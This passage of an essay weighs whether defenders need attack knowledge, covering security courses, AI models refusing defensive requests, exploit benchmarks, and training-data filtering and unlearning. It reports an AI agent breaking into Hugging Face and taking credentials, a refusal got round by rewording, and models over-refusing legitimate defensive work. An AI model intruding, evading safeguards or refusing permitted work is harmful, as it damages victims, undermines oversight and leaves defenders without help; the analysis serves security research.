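The most effective attacks suggest why good defenders also attacked well. These attacks opened several files at once, which exposed monitors that kept one set of permissions for all files instead of a separate set for each. A student who understood where the permissions belonged could avoid this mistake and would know to look for it in other people's code. Students who avoided it generally avoided simpler mistakes too, so ordinary programming skill may explain success at both tasks.

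Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that students may benefit more from an emphasis on defense, though they acknowledge that their results do not prove causation. The suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. Every student defended first and attacked second, and none wrote another monitor afterward, so the experiment could not have detected even a large improvement in defense from attacking.

The contest in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison with teams. Ruef and colleagues designed it because existing security contests did not test whether people could build secure systems. Small teams first wrote software to a specification that included security goals. Teams then looked for defects in one another's software and had to prove each one with a test case, earning more points for defects that affected security. Finally, the builders repaired their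 programs and recovered points when several reports described the same defect. Building and breaking had separate scores and prizes, so a team could do well at one and badly at the other.

The skills were correlated here too. Teams that had built successfully were significantly better at finding security flaws in other teams' programs. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis of the contests, also reported this result.

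These results don't show that either skill produced the other. The teams had volunteered, and the strongest ones may have had more experience, more time or better programmers, all of which would help with both tasks. A team that has just built a program also knows which parts of the specification are hard to get right, and so where its rivals probably went wrong. To test whether breaking improves building, the organizers would have had to randomly assign some teams to practice attacks before they wrote anything.

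Both projects undermine the idea that someone can defend code well without being able to attack it, but they give much less support for teaching exploits to programmers. The attackers at New York University had to read a program and work out what its author had wrongly assumed, which did not require a collection of published exploits. Building such a program themselves may have prepared them well for that.

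### The virus-writing course at Calgary

Specialists have the strongest case for needing exploit detail, but even they have disagreed about how much they need. In spring 2003, the University of Calgary announced a fall course called Computer Viruses and Malware. Other universities had already taught the subject, but Calgary's course differed, according to ITBusiness.ca, because its assignments involved creating malware. Students would also study countermeasures, law and ethics.

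John Aycock, who taught the virus-writing course, argued that professionals who want to stop viruses should be able to write one, according to Virus Bulletin's strongly disapproving article *School without thought* (2003). Two associated networks of anti-virus professionals jointly called the exercise "completely unnecessary". According to eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, they argued that students could instead take apart viruses already in circulation, or write harmless programs that showed how an infection gets in but could not copy themselves. Graham Cluley of the anti-virus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that there were already 80,000 viruses and that the world did not need more escaping from universities. Some companies said they would not hire anyone who had taken the course.

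The university refused to drop the course and described its precautions, which Aycock and Barker (2004) later detailed in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*. Students had to sign a legal agreement, and about a fifth of the course went to law and ethics before anyone entered the laboratory. The room had brick walls, a single door, two cameras and no outside network connection. Students worked in pairs, and a computer would not start a session until both partners had logged in, so a student would need a partner's cooperation to break the rules. At the end of the course, technicians wiped the hard drives. Aycock and Barker reported no security problems, though they admitted that their plan for an escaped virus needed work.

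These precautions addressed Cluley's worry about escape but not the objection that writing viruses was unnecessary. Aycock and Barker explicitly left the teaching method out of their paper. When the university added spam and spyware to the course in 2005, Aycock said students would learn how such programs spread and interact with a system, according to Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005). The industry was friendlier this time. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quotes the head of SurfControl, a filtering company, as preferring to hire engineers who already knew how spam worked. That preference supports teaching the subject, but an engineer could know how spam works without having written any.

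Both sides accepted that specialists should study working attacks. The anti-virus professionals recommended taking apart live viruses, which involves working with exploit detail, but they objected to producing new malware. The dispute also had little to do with the every-defender claim, because Calgary was teaching advanced students who might go on to fight malware for a living.

Neither side offered measurements. The university could have asked half of a class to write a virus and the other half to analyze one, and then given everyone an unfamiliar virus to stop. But a single class would probably have been too small to settle the question, and Mink's experiment, with 40 students, was too small as well.

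## What happens when a defender's AI tool refuses attack material?

Both sides of the Calgary dispute agreed that specialists should study real attacks. Specialists now use AI models for much of the reading. Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, with safeguards that can block requests. In July 2026, such safeguards hindered people investigating a real break-in.

### The Hugging Face investigation

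Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and taken several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent left a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders had to reconstruct the order of events, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. A language model can do this quickly, but it has to read the log, which was full of real attack commands and exploit payloads (the code an exploit delivers to its target).

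The team first sent this material to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face said, they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

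Five days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder had been a combination of its own models, which it was testing with reduced refusals.

Other people drew bolder conclusions from the case than Hugging Face did. As Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised open models for letting his team work "without asking anyone's permission", though his business also depends on such models. The company's own disclosure adds that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The SANS forensics instructor Mari DeGrazia, in *When Frontier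 Models Say No*, gives similar advice but recommends keeping commercial models as well. (DeGrazia teaches a course on running local ones.)

The case shows that safeguards can block a legitimate responder in the middle of an incident. The damage is harder to judge, because Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost by switching models. It was also better equipped than most victims, since running open-weight models is part of its business. The responders needed a model to read exploit detail, not write it. Anti-virus professionals had insisted on this distinction in 2003, but the safeguards did not reflect it.

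### 2,390 requests from a competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused requests from defenders. The 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working computer systems from professional red teams. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent.

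| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a listed attack word | 30.5% |
| Without a listed attack word | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The main finding is that models refused requests containing a security-sensitive word 2.72 times as often as requests without one. A program sorted the requests by searching for eleven words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "dump". Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they did not pair each request with a neutral version of itself, so students who used these words may also have been asking for more dangerous things.

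The eleven words also account for fewer refusals than the ratio suggests. Based on the rates in the table, only about 120 requests contained a listed word, and models refused about 36 of those. There were 291 refusals in all, so roughly seven in eight were of requests with none of the words.

Students who stated their authorization, by mentioning the competition or saying they were on the blue team, met more refusals than those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to refuse more often when a request includes a claim that attackers often make. Students may also have justified themselves mainly when their requests looked suspicious.

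To separate these explanations, the researchers had the refused requests reworded to leave out the claim of authorization, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This supports their view, but a model may answer a refused request on the second try even with the same wording, and they report no test of that. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50 percent for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorization, seems to come from only about ten requests.

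All these rates are probably too high because a program identified refusals by looking for typical phrases. In a check of 200 responses, it labeled 50 percent as refusals, while human readers labeled 35 percent. The models are also old, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a defender would be refused today.

### Why would a model refuse to help with hardening?

The most surprising result in the table is that models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with system hardening, a higher rate than for malware. Hardening is basic security hygiene. One of the phrases that put a request in this group was "CIS benchmark", the name of the Center for Internet Security's guides to secure configuration. CIS had rated secure configuration its most effective safeguard against common attacks.

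The likely reason is that writing about defense resembles writing about attack. An administrator who wants to stop intruders from copying passwords out of a computer's memory has to name the technique, and the term "credential dumping" looks much the same in a defender's question as in an attacker's.

Shared words can't be the whole explanation, because Campbell and colleagues put any request that mentioned "exploit" or "malware" in a separate group. Their other tests, in which they trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, point to a broader resemblance. Given one refused and one answered request, a program that used only information about attack words and authorization would rate the refused one as more likely to be refused about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A program that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning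 of a whole text, would do so about 83 percent of the time.

The 43.8 percent figure may be unreliable, because Campbell and colleagues do not say how many requests were in the group. It could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160. If there were only 16 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 67 percent. Even 23 percent would be well above the average, but the claim that hardening has the highest refusal rate would then be weak.

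If the pattern is real, a safeguard against attack material can block even defenders who only practice basic security hygiene. This is awkward for people who think defenders need little else, because they might expect the safeguard not to affect such defenders. Supporters of "offense informs defense" can take some encouragement from how hard it is to describe a defense without describing an attack. But this overlap between texts doesn't show that the administrator needs to know how the attack works. Someone can switch off an outdated protocol without knowing how intruders abuse it, yet an AI tool may still refuse to explain how to switch it off.

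The finding of zero refusals for log analysis seems to contradict what happened at Hugging Face. The way requests were sorted explains at least part of the difference, since a request about logs that also mentioned malware or a breach went into another group. The remaining log requests were probably routine, such as how to search a log, whereas Hugging Face's responders submitted the attacker's own commands.

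### The "safety penalty"

David Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, makes the strongest general complaint about such refusals in *The safety penalty* (2026). He argues that security teams have handed the "brain" of their operations to a few AI providers because they can't afford to build comparable models. When a safeguard blocks legitimate work, an analyst has to do it by hand, which takes up valuable time during an incident. Attackers avoid this problem by choosing a model that doesn't refuse them or by removing the safety training from an open-weight one.

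Bianco thinks defenders used to have good reason to accept refusals, because commercial models were far ahead of open-weight ones. Now commercial models' safeguards are getting tighter, and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. He therefore wants organizations to record how often their models refuse, and to keep a fallback or use a model that won't refuse at all. He calls this "operational sovereignty", meaning the organization has the final say over what its AI may do.

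Cisco has a commercial interest here, since it sells security products and Talos sells incident response. Bianco also says that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, but that claim does not appear in Hugging Face's disclosure.

His argument partly defeats itself. If open-weight models are nearly as good, attackers and defenders both lose little by using them, and a refusal does little more to defenders than make them set one up. If open-weight models are much worse, a refusal hurts defenders more, but it also holds attackers back. Defenders still have a practical disadvantage, because a hospital may lack the hardware and staff to run a large model, while a criminal group needs only one working setup to attack many hospitals.

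### The developers' reply

Developers admit that they block harmless requests, and some do it on purpose. Anthropic screens Claude Opus 5's traffic by using a probe to check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, and a separate AI model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic sorts security work into four classes, from prohibited to benign, and counts incident response, log analysis, malware reverse engineering and defensive configuration as benign. By its own standard, it should have allowed a request like Hugging Face's.

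Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 security requests arrive and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99 percent of the attackers' requests and 5 percent of the rest will stop 99 attacks and 495 harmless requests, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. Loosening the classifier would block fewer defenders but let more attackers through.

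At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably aren't doing security work, so it may be a poor estimate of how often defenders trigger them.

One remedy is for developers to exempt users whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its exemption program after the break-in. Anthropic's equivalent has a tier for defenders that covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a two-day target for decisions and warns that approved users may still be wrongly blocked at times. Two days is a long time to wait with an intruder in the network, so an exemption mainly helps organizations that apply in advance. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the Hugging Face case, argued in an article for SANS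 that the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

The other remedy is to block less for everyone. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Programmers write software as source code, so people who have the code can often fix the flaws they find. The safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers more often have only the compiled version. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected the safeguards to intervene about 85 percent less often than with Fable 5.

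This helps programmers more than it helps someone with a log full of exploit payloads. Anthropic also reported fewer mistaken blocks on defensive work such as incident response, but in October it still warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models.

### Refusal is not ignorance

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported fears among security experts that developers would now remove abilities that defenders rely on. Removing an ability is different from blocking a request, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer.

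OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows two responses from GPT-5.5 to the same request for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability. With the standard safeguards, the model declines and offers a safer alternative, but for a vetted user it writes the exploit. OpenAI also says that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialized work, mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

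Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Campbell and colleagues give a humbler example. A student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, as training for a team. The model refused, but gave a full answer after a slight rewording. (The request also suggests that not everything the students wanted was plainly defensive.)

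Refusals don't show what would happen if a developer removed attack writing from the training data. An exemption lifts a block immediately, but it can't supply knowledge that a model never acquired. A responder whose tool refuses knows to try another, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge might accept the log and misread it, and the responder might not notice. The model might also interpret the log well enough, since it contained the attacker's commands and good general programming knowledge might be enough to work out what they did.

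Hugging Face's experience and the competition requests are evidence that responders want models that can handle exploit detail, and that even people doing routine hardening want answers that touch on attacks. Measuring the effect of filtering training data would require giving the same defensive tasks to two versions of a model, one trained with the attack material and one without. The safeguards would have to be off, as they were when Anthropic measured Opus 5's hacking ability, because otherwise the test would measure what the safeguards block instead of what the models know.

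## Does a model trained without attack material still help defenders?

Anthropic tried to limit the hacking skill of several models it released in 2026. Its tests of those models give a first, indirect idea of what defenders lose when a developer does this. More direct experiments remove a subject from the training text or from a finished model, but many of them are about biology or medicine.

### Models with less cyber training

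The first of these models was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which means weakening them without weakening its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the difference doesn't show whether the efforts worked.

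Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from its next two models, Opus 4.8 and then Opus 5 (released in July). Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill the model shows probably comes from general improvement. The card compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic offers only to vetted users. The comparison is clearest in three of the tests, all run with the safeguards off.

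The first, OSS-Fuzz, is named after a Google project that feeds odd input to widely used open-source programs until they crash. Anthropic selected about 830 entry points, the places where such input enters a program, from 228 projects. The model gets an entry point but no hint about where a flaw might be. It must find an input that makes the program mishandle its memory, then use the crash to take control of the program. A crash alone scores 0.2. The score rises as the model gains more control over what the program writes to memory and where, and reaches 1.0 when the model can redirect the program's execution.

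In the Firefox test, Anthropic gives the model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found in version 147 of the browser, so the model does not have to search for flaws itself. (Mozilla fixed the flaws in version 148.) The model has five attempts per group to build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. It gets half the points for controlling a register, a small storage location that holds a value the processor is working on. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which would normally confine the attacker, so even an exploit that earns full points would not be enough to break into a real user's computer.

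ExploitBench also starts from known flaws, 41 of them in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. It can collect up to 16 "flags" for steps from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. The test replays each exploit with the memory rearranged, so a model can't score by hard-coding an address that worked once.

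| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial control, of 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: working exploits, of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: average flags, with prompts to keep trying | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

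Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but not as good at developing exploits. That would be good for defenders, because a programmer has to find a flaw to repair it but seldom has to build a working attack. If the two skills are separate, an AI developer could give everyone a model that can find vulnerabilities but not develop exploits.

Further tests give more mixed results. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can carry out an attack in several dependent stages, with simulated employees and monitoring as obstacles. Opus 4.8 solved 24.4 percent of the challenges, Opus 5 solved 33.7 percent and Mythos 5 solved 47 percent. ExploitGym tests whether a model can produce working exploits for 869 known flaws. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym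 with a two-hour budget but falls behind with six hours. In the UK AI Security Institute's network tests, the two models did about equally well.

The gap persisted with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports in its September system card that the model substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz, Firefox, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But Mythos 5.1 is also newer and generally stronger, so its lead adds little to the July evidence on the effect of cyber training.

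### Are finding and exploiting separate skills?

Only OSS-Fuzz measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities. The Firefox test and ExploitBench both give the model the flaw's location at the start, so a partial score on either reflects the early stages of exploitation. Anthropic still cites the Firefox result as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities.

The near-tie on OSS-Fuzz could also be a ceiling effect. Anthropic chose entry points for which it already had an input that causes a crash. If the last 20 percent of targets are difficult for some shared reason, two models of different ability would both stop near 80 percent. The counts of complete exploits are small. If the two models were equally good at producing them, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would still occur about 5 times in 100. The Firefox difference of 221 to 131 is far too large to be due to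 chance.

A deeper problem is that a single skill can produce the same pattern. For example, finding a flaw might take one difficult step and a complete exploit ten, all equally hard, and three models might differ only in how often they get a step right.

| Invented model | Gets the first step right | Gets all ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 70% | about 3% |
| Middle | 92% | about 43% |
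| Strongest | 98% | about 82% |

The middle model looks almost as good as the strongest at finding flaws and about half as good at exploiting them, although neither is specially skilled at exploitation. The gap widens because exploiting a flaw takes a longer chain of steps, which magnifies small differences in reliability. The real Firefox results are roughly similar. Once Opus 5 had at least partial control, it went on to produce a working exploit 60 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Mythos 5 and 13 percent for Opus 4.8.

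Mythos 5 did have an advantage in general ability. At its release, Anthropic called it the most capable model the company had ever trained. But Opus 5 equaled or beat it on many tests outside security, so the large gap in Firefox exploits looks more specific to security than general ability alone would suggest. Some difference in training may well explain it. However, the comparison is evidence about the effect of cyber training only if Mythos 5 received such training, and the two models must also differ in many other ways.

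The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is stronger evidence against the idea that a developer can keep exploit skill out by not teaching it. Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from both, but complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 and working Firefox exploits from 22 to 131. On CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8, not far below Mythos Preview's 83.1, according to figures in R&D World. Opus 4.8 could therefore have seemed good with flaws but harmless with exploits, a combination that did not last beyond that release.

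These models are also poor evidence about filtering. Leaving hacking tasks out of a model's later training doesn't remove breach reports and published exploits from the text it first learns from. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered the training data for Opus 5, but its description of that process doesn't mention removing writing about attacks. Opus 5 probably learned about attacks from text without practicing them.

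So a model can apparently be very useful for finding flaws in source code without deliberate training in security. But defenders also have to repair flaws, explain alarms and work out from logs what an intruder did, and none of these tests covers any of that work.

### Removing a subject before training

Biology offers a much more direct test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on filtered versions of it. They wanted the filtered models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but to match the others at everything else.

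The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched all the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of the training documents passed this search. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the others. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

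O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, while random guessing should get 25 percent. To limit such shortcuts, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they had the model judge each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

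The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the removed material. The researchers continued training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The resistance lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as in models that had learned the material and then received other safeguards. This resistance is the main attraction of filtering for open-weight models.

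But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered ones. The researchers had deliberately made the questions trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract, so the result shows only that a filtered model can look up an answer in a text. Even that seems somewhat encouraging for defenders, because an incident responder also supplies the material, such as a log full of the intruder's commands. But a responder needs more than lookup, because a log of attack commands usually lacks the plain explanation found in an abstract.

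The check on harmless knowledge has the same gap. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to test whether ordinary biology knowledge survived, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. That was sensible for their purpose, but defenders need this neighboring knowledge. A doctor facing an outbreak needs virology, much as a security responder needs to know how intruders steal passwords.

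In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filter reduced the score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Because guessing gets 25 percent, they describe this as a 33 percent reduction, from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. They saw no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. However, the unfiltered model scored only a little better than guessing, and the filtered one kept two-thirds of that margin.

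Their work also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. They built six kinds of classifier and tested most of them on artificial documents, half-expecting the one that did best to be the best filter. That was a large model following written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to double-check the results of a smaller classifier. Filtering with the two together made the trained model slightly better at the hazardous questions, although the aim was to make it worse. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents, and because harm is hard to define in a short set of instructions.

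### Filtering words instead of documents

A mostly useful document can contain a little material that a developer wants to remove. A breach report, for instance, may give the intruder's command in one line and explain how to prevent a repeat in ten pages. Language models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents, learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

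Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. In one variant, an unwanted token stays in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In the other, a blank marker replaces the token. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They chose medicine because models of that size know too little about dangerous subjects to test removing that knowledge.

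For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less damage to a model's knowledge of biology than removing documents. Token filtering also worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford measure the effect by how many times more computing power the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the factor was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about what guessing would.

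In principle, this method could remove the working script from a web page about password spraying and leave the surrounding explanation. But attack and defense are harder to separate than medicine and biology. Rathi and Radford removed material about diseases and treatments together. A developer who wants to help defenders has to remove attack material and keep the defenses against it, which is like removing diseases while keeping their treatments, and their experiment didn't attempt that.

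Two of their other results bear on the worry that a filtered model might misread a log without anyone noticing. Models trained with token filtering gave answers to common free-form medical questions that were about four times less coherent and ten times less correct. Correctness fell further than coherence, so some answers probably read well but were wrong. More reassuringly, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A model may therefore be able to detect questions on subjects filtered from its training data, and a developer could perhaps train it to flag them.

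### Why Anthropic decided against filtering for biology

Despite these results, Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at the company, explained the decision publicly and granted that filtering has an advantage that is hard to get any other way. A model that has no information about a subject can't help anyone with that subject, even after someone tricks the model or steals its parameters.

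But when Anthropic removed only text directly about these weapons, the models' related abilities fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. To go further, Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become weaker as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen conversations, because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

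Wei gave no measurements, and part of the argument is a prediction about what more research would have found. Wei's argument contradicts O'Brien and colleagues less than it first appears to. Their models were small, had no tools and mainly had to recall facts. Anthropic wanted to know whether a far more capable model, with access to the web, could still help someone build a weapon. A missing fact matters a great deal for a small model without tools, but less for a model that can look it up or work it out.

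Wei allowed that filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses, but writing about computer attacks has many. The keyword method from *Deep Ignorance* flags any document that contains two listed terms, so it would have trouble with the vocabulary that attackers and defenders share. That shared vocabulary is probably also why some defenders' requests are refused.

Filtering may also be less effective for hacking than for biology because a model can test a guess about a program by running it and get the result within seconds, while testing a guess about a virus requires a laboratory. A good programmer with a computer can therefore rediscover more of the missing knowledge than a good biologist without a laboratory can. The rise in exploit skill from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is consistent with this idea, though both models were probably trained on plenty of material about attacks. If the idea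 is right, filtering would hinder both attackers and defenders less than the biology experiments suggest.

### Unlearning attack knowledge

Researchers have tried to remove cyber knowledge more directly by unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Unlearning costs much less than training a new model, and it provides the best available data on how removal affects closely related, ordinary security knowledge.

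Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, applied a range of unlearning methods to Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They used the cyber part of WMDP to measure how much knowledge of cyberattacks the methods removed. They measured side effects with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and looked separately at its computer security questions. Guessing gets about 25 percent on each.

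| Method | Hazardous cyber questions | Computer security questions | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.0% | 65% | 58.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3% | 24% | 24.7% |
| Gradient ascent with practice on text to keep | 29.9% | 37% | 57.5% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 45% | 57.1% |
| LAT | 26.4% | 46% | 55.9% |
| NPO | 43.2% | 65% | 57.2% |
| PGU | 32.5% | 62% | 57.8% |
| AGTAO (Li and colleagues' own) | 25.3% | 68% | 58.3% |

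Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, wrecked the whole model. The next row is more worrying because the damage is easy to miss. When the model also trained on text it was supposed to keep, it lost almost nothing on the exam as a whole, but its computer security score fell from 65 to 37 percent. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the subject, removed half of its computer security knowledge, measured by its score above random guessing. A developer who checked only general ability would have approved both of these models. Filtering studies that report no loss on unrelated subjects may have missed similar damage.

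The last two rows show that the damage isn't inevitable. PGU removed about 60 percent of the model's above-chance score on the hazardous questions and left computer security nearly intact. AGTAO, which adjusts the training whenever removing hazardous knowledge would interfere with retaining other knowledge, removed almost all of it with no visible loss. An independent test would be useful, because Li and colleagues designed this method and had every reason to tune it well. The computer security exam also has only 100 questions, too few for the rise from 65 to 68 percent to be meaningful. Even so, scores fell by 20 points or more under some methods and not at all under others, which suggests that clumsy methods cause much of the damage.

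It is also unclear whether all the questions labeled hazardous really are. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) read a sample of 128 questions from the cyber part of WMDP and judged 20 of them harmless. One asked which command changes a file's permissions, and another asked how to compress files, both of which system administrators need to know. Given the sample size, the harmless share of the full set of 1,987 questions is probably between 10 and 23 percent.

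A perfect unlearning method should therefore leave the score above 25 percent. Easley and Farquhar calculated the expected score for the model they used, Gemma 2 9B, which began at 58 percent. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its usual accuracy on the 20 harmless ones, it would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30 percent. If it answered all the harmless ones correctly while still guessing on the dangerous ones, it would score 37 percent, which matches its actual score after they applied their method. It also did as well as before on general computing questions.

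By the same arithmetic, the target score for Li and colleagues' model is about 28 percent. AGTAO lowered the model's score to 25.3 percent, so the model probably lost some harmless knowledge that the computer security exam didn't cover. A lower score on a hazard test is therefore not always better for a defender.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) found in *Capability-Gated Language Models* that cyber knowledge was harder to suppress than biology knowledge. They wanted one model to serve different users, with some abilities restricted for some of them. In a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, they searched for parts of the network they could restrict to lower its scores on hazardous biology, chemistry or cyber questions. They chose the best settings on half of the questions and checked them once on the other half. On the second half, the reduction in hazardous knowledge shrank by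 half or more, and for cyber it reversed, with the model doing better on the hazardous questions when restricted than when unrestricted. The restrictions also damaged the model's performance on related harmless subjects that had seemed safe in the first half.

One explanation is that cyber knowledge is less concentrated, because so much of it is ordinary knowledge of how computers work. The harmless questions in WMDP support this explanation. But results from a single small model can't establish it, and the search may instead have overfit to the first half of the questions. Studies that choose their settings and report results on the same questions could have the same problem without anyone noticing.

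Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for filtering. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods published up to the middle of 2026. It counts a model as having forgotten something only if the model is equivalent to one that never trained on it, and none of the methods achieves this. Most only stop a model from expressing the knowledge, and an attacker who can retrain the model may recover it.

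Unlearning and filtering could therefore affect defenders differently. Unlearning alters a network that has already learned attack and defense together, so it may damage defensive knowledge that filtering would have spared. However, a filtered model never learns defensive ideas from attack writing, which an unlearned model could have learned before the unlearning. The table from Li and colleagues shows that losses in computer security are a real risk, but it can't be used to estimate how large they would be after filtering.

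### Adding security text instead

Some security companies have added security text to a model's training instead of filtering it out. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B and Trend Micro's Primus models, both from 2025, are 8-billion-parameter Llama models from Meta that the companies trained further on text about cybersecurity. The companies reported better scores than the original models on tests of security knowledge. This suggests that ordinary web text leaves a small model short of security knowledge that defenders can use, and that further training on security text helps.

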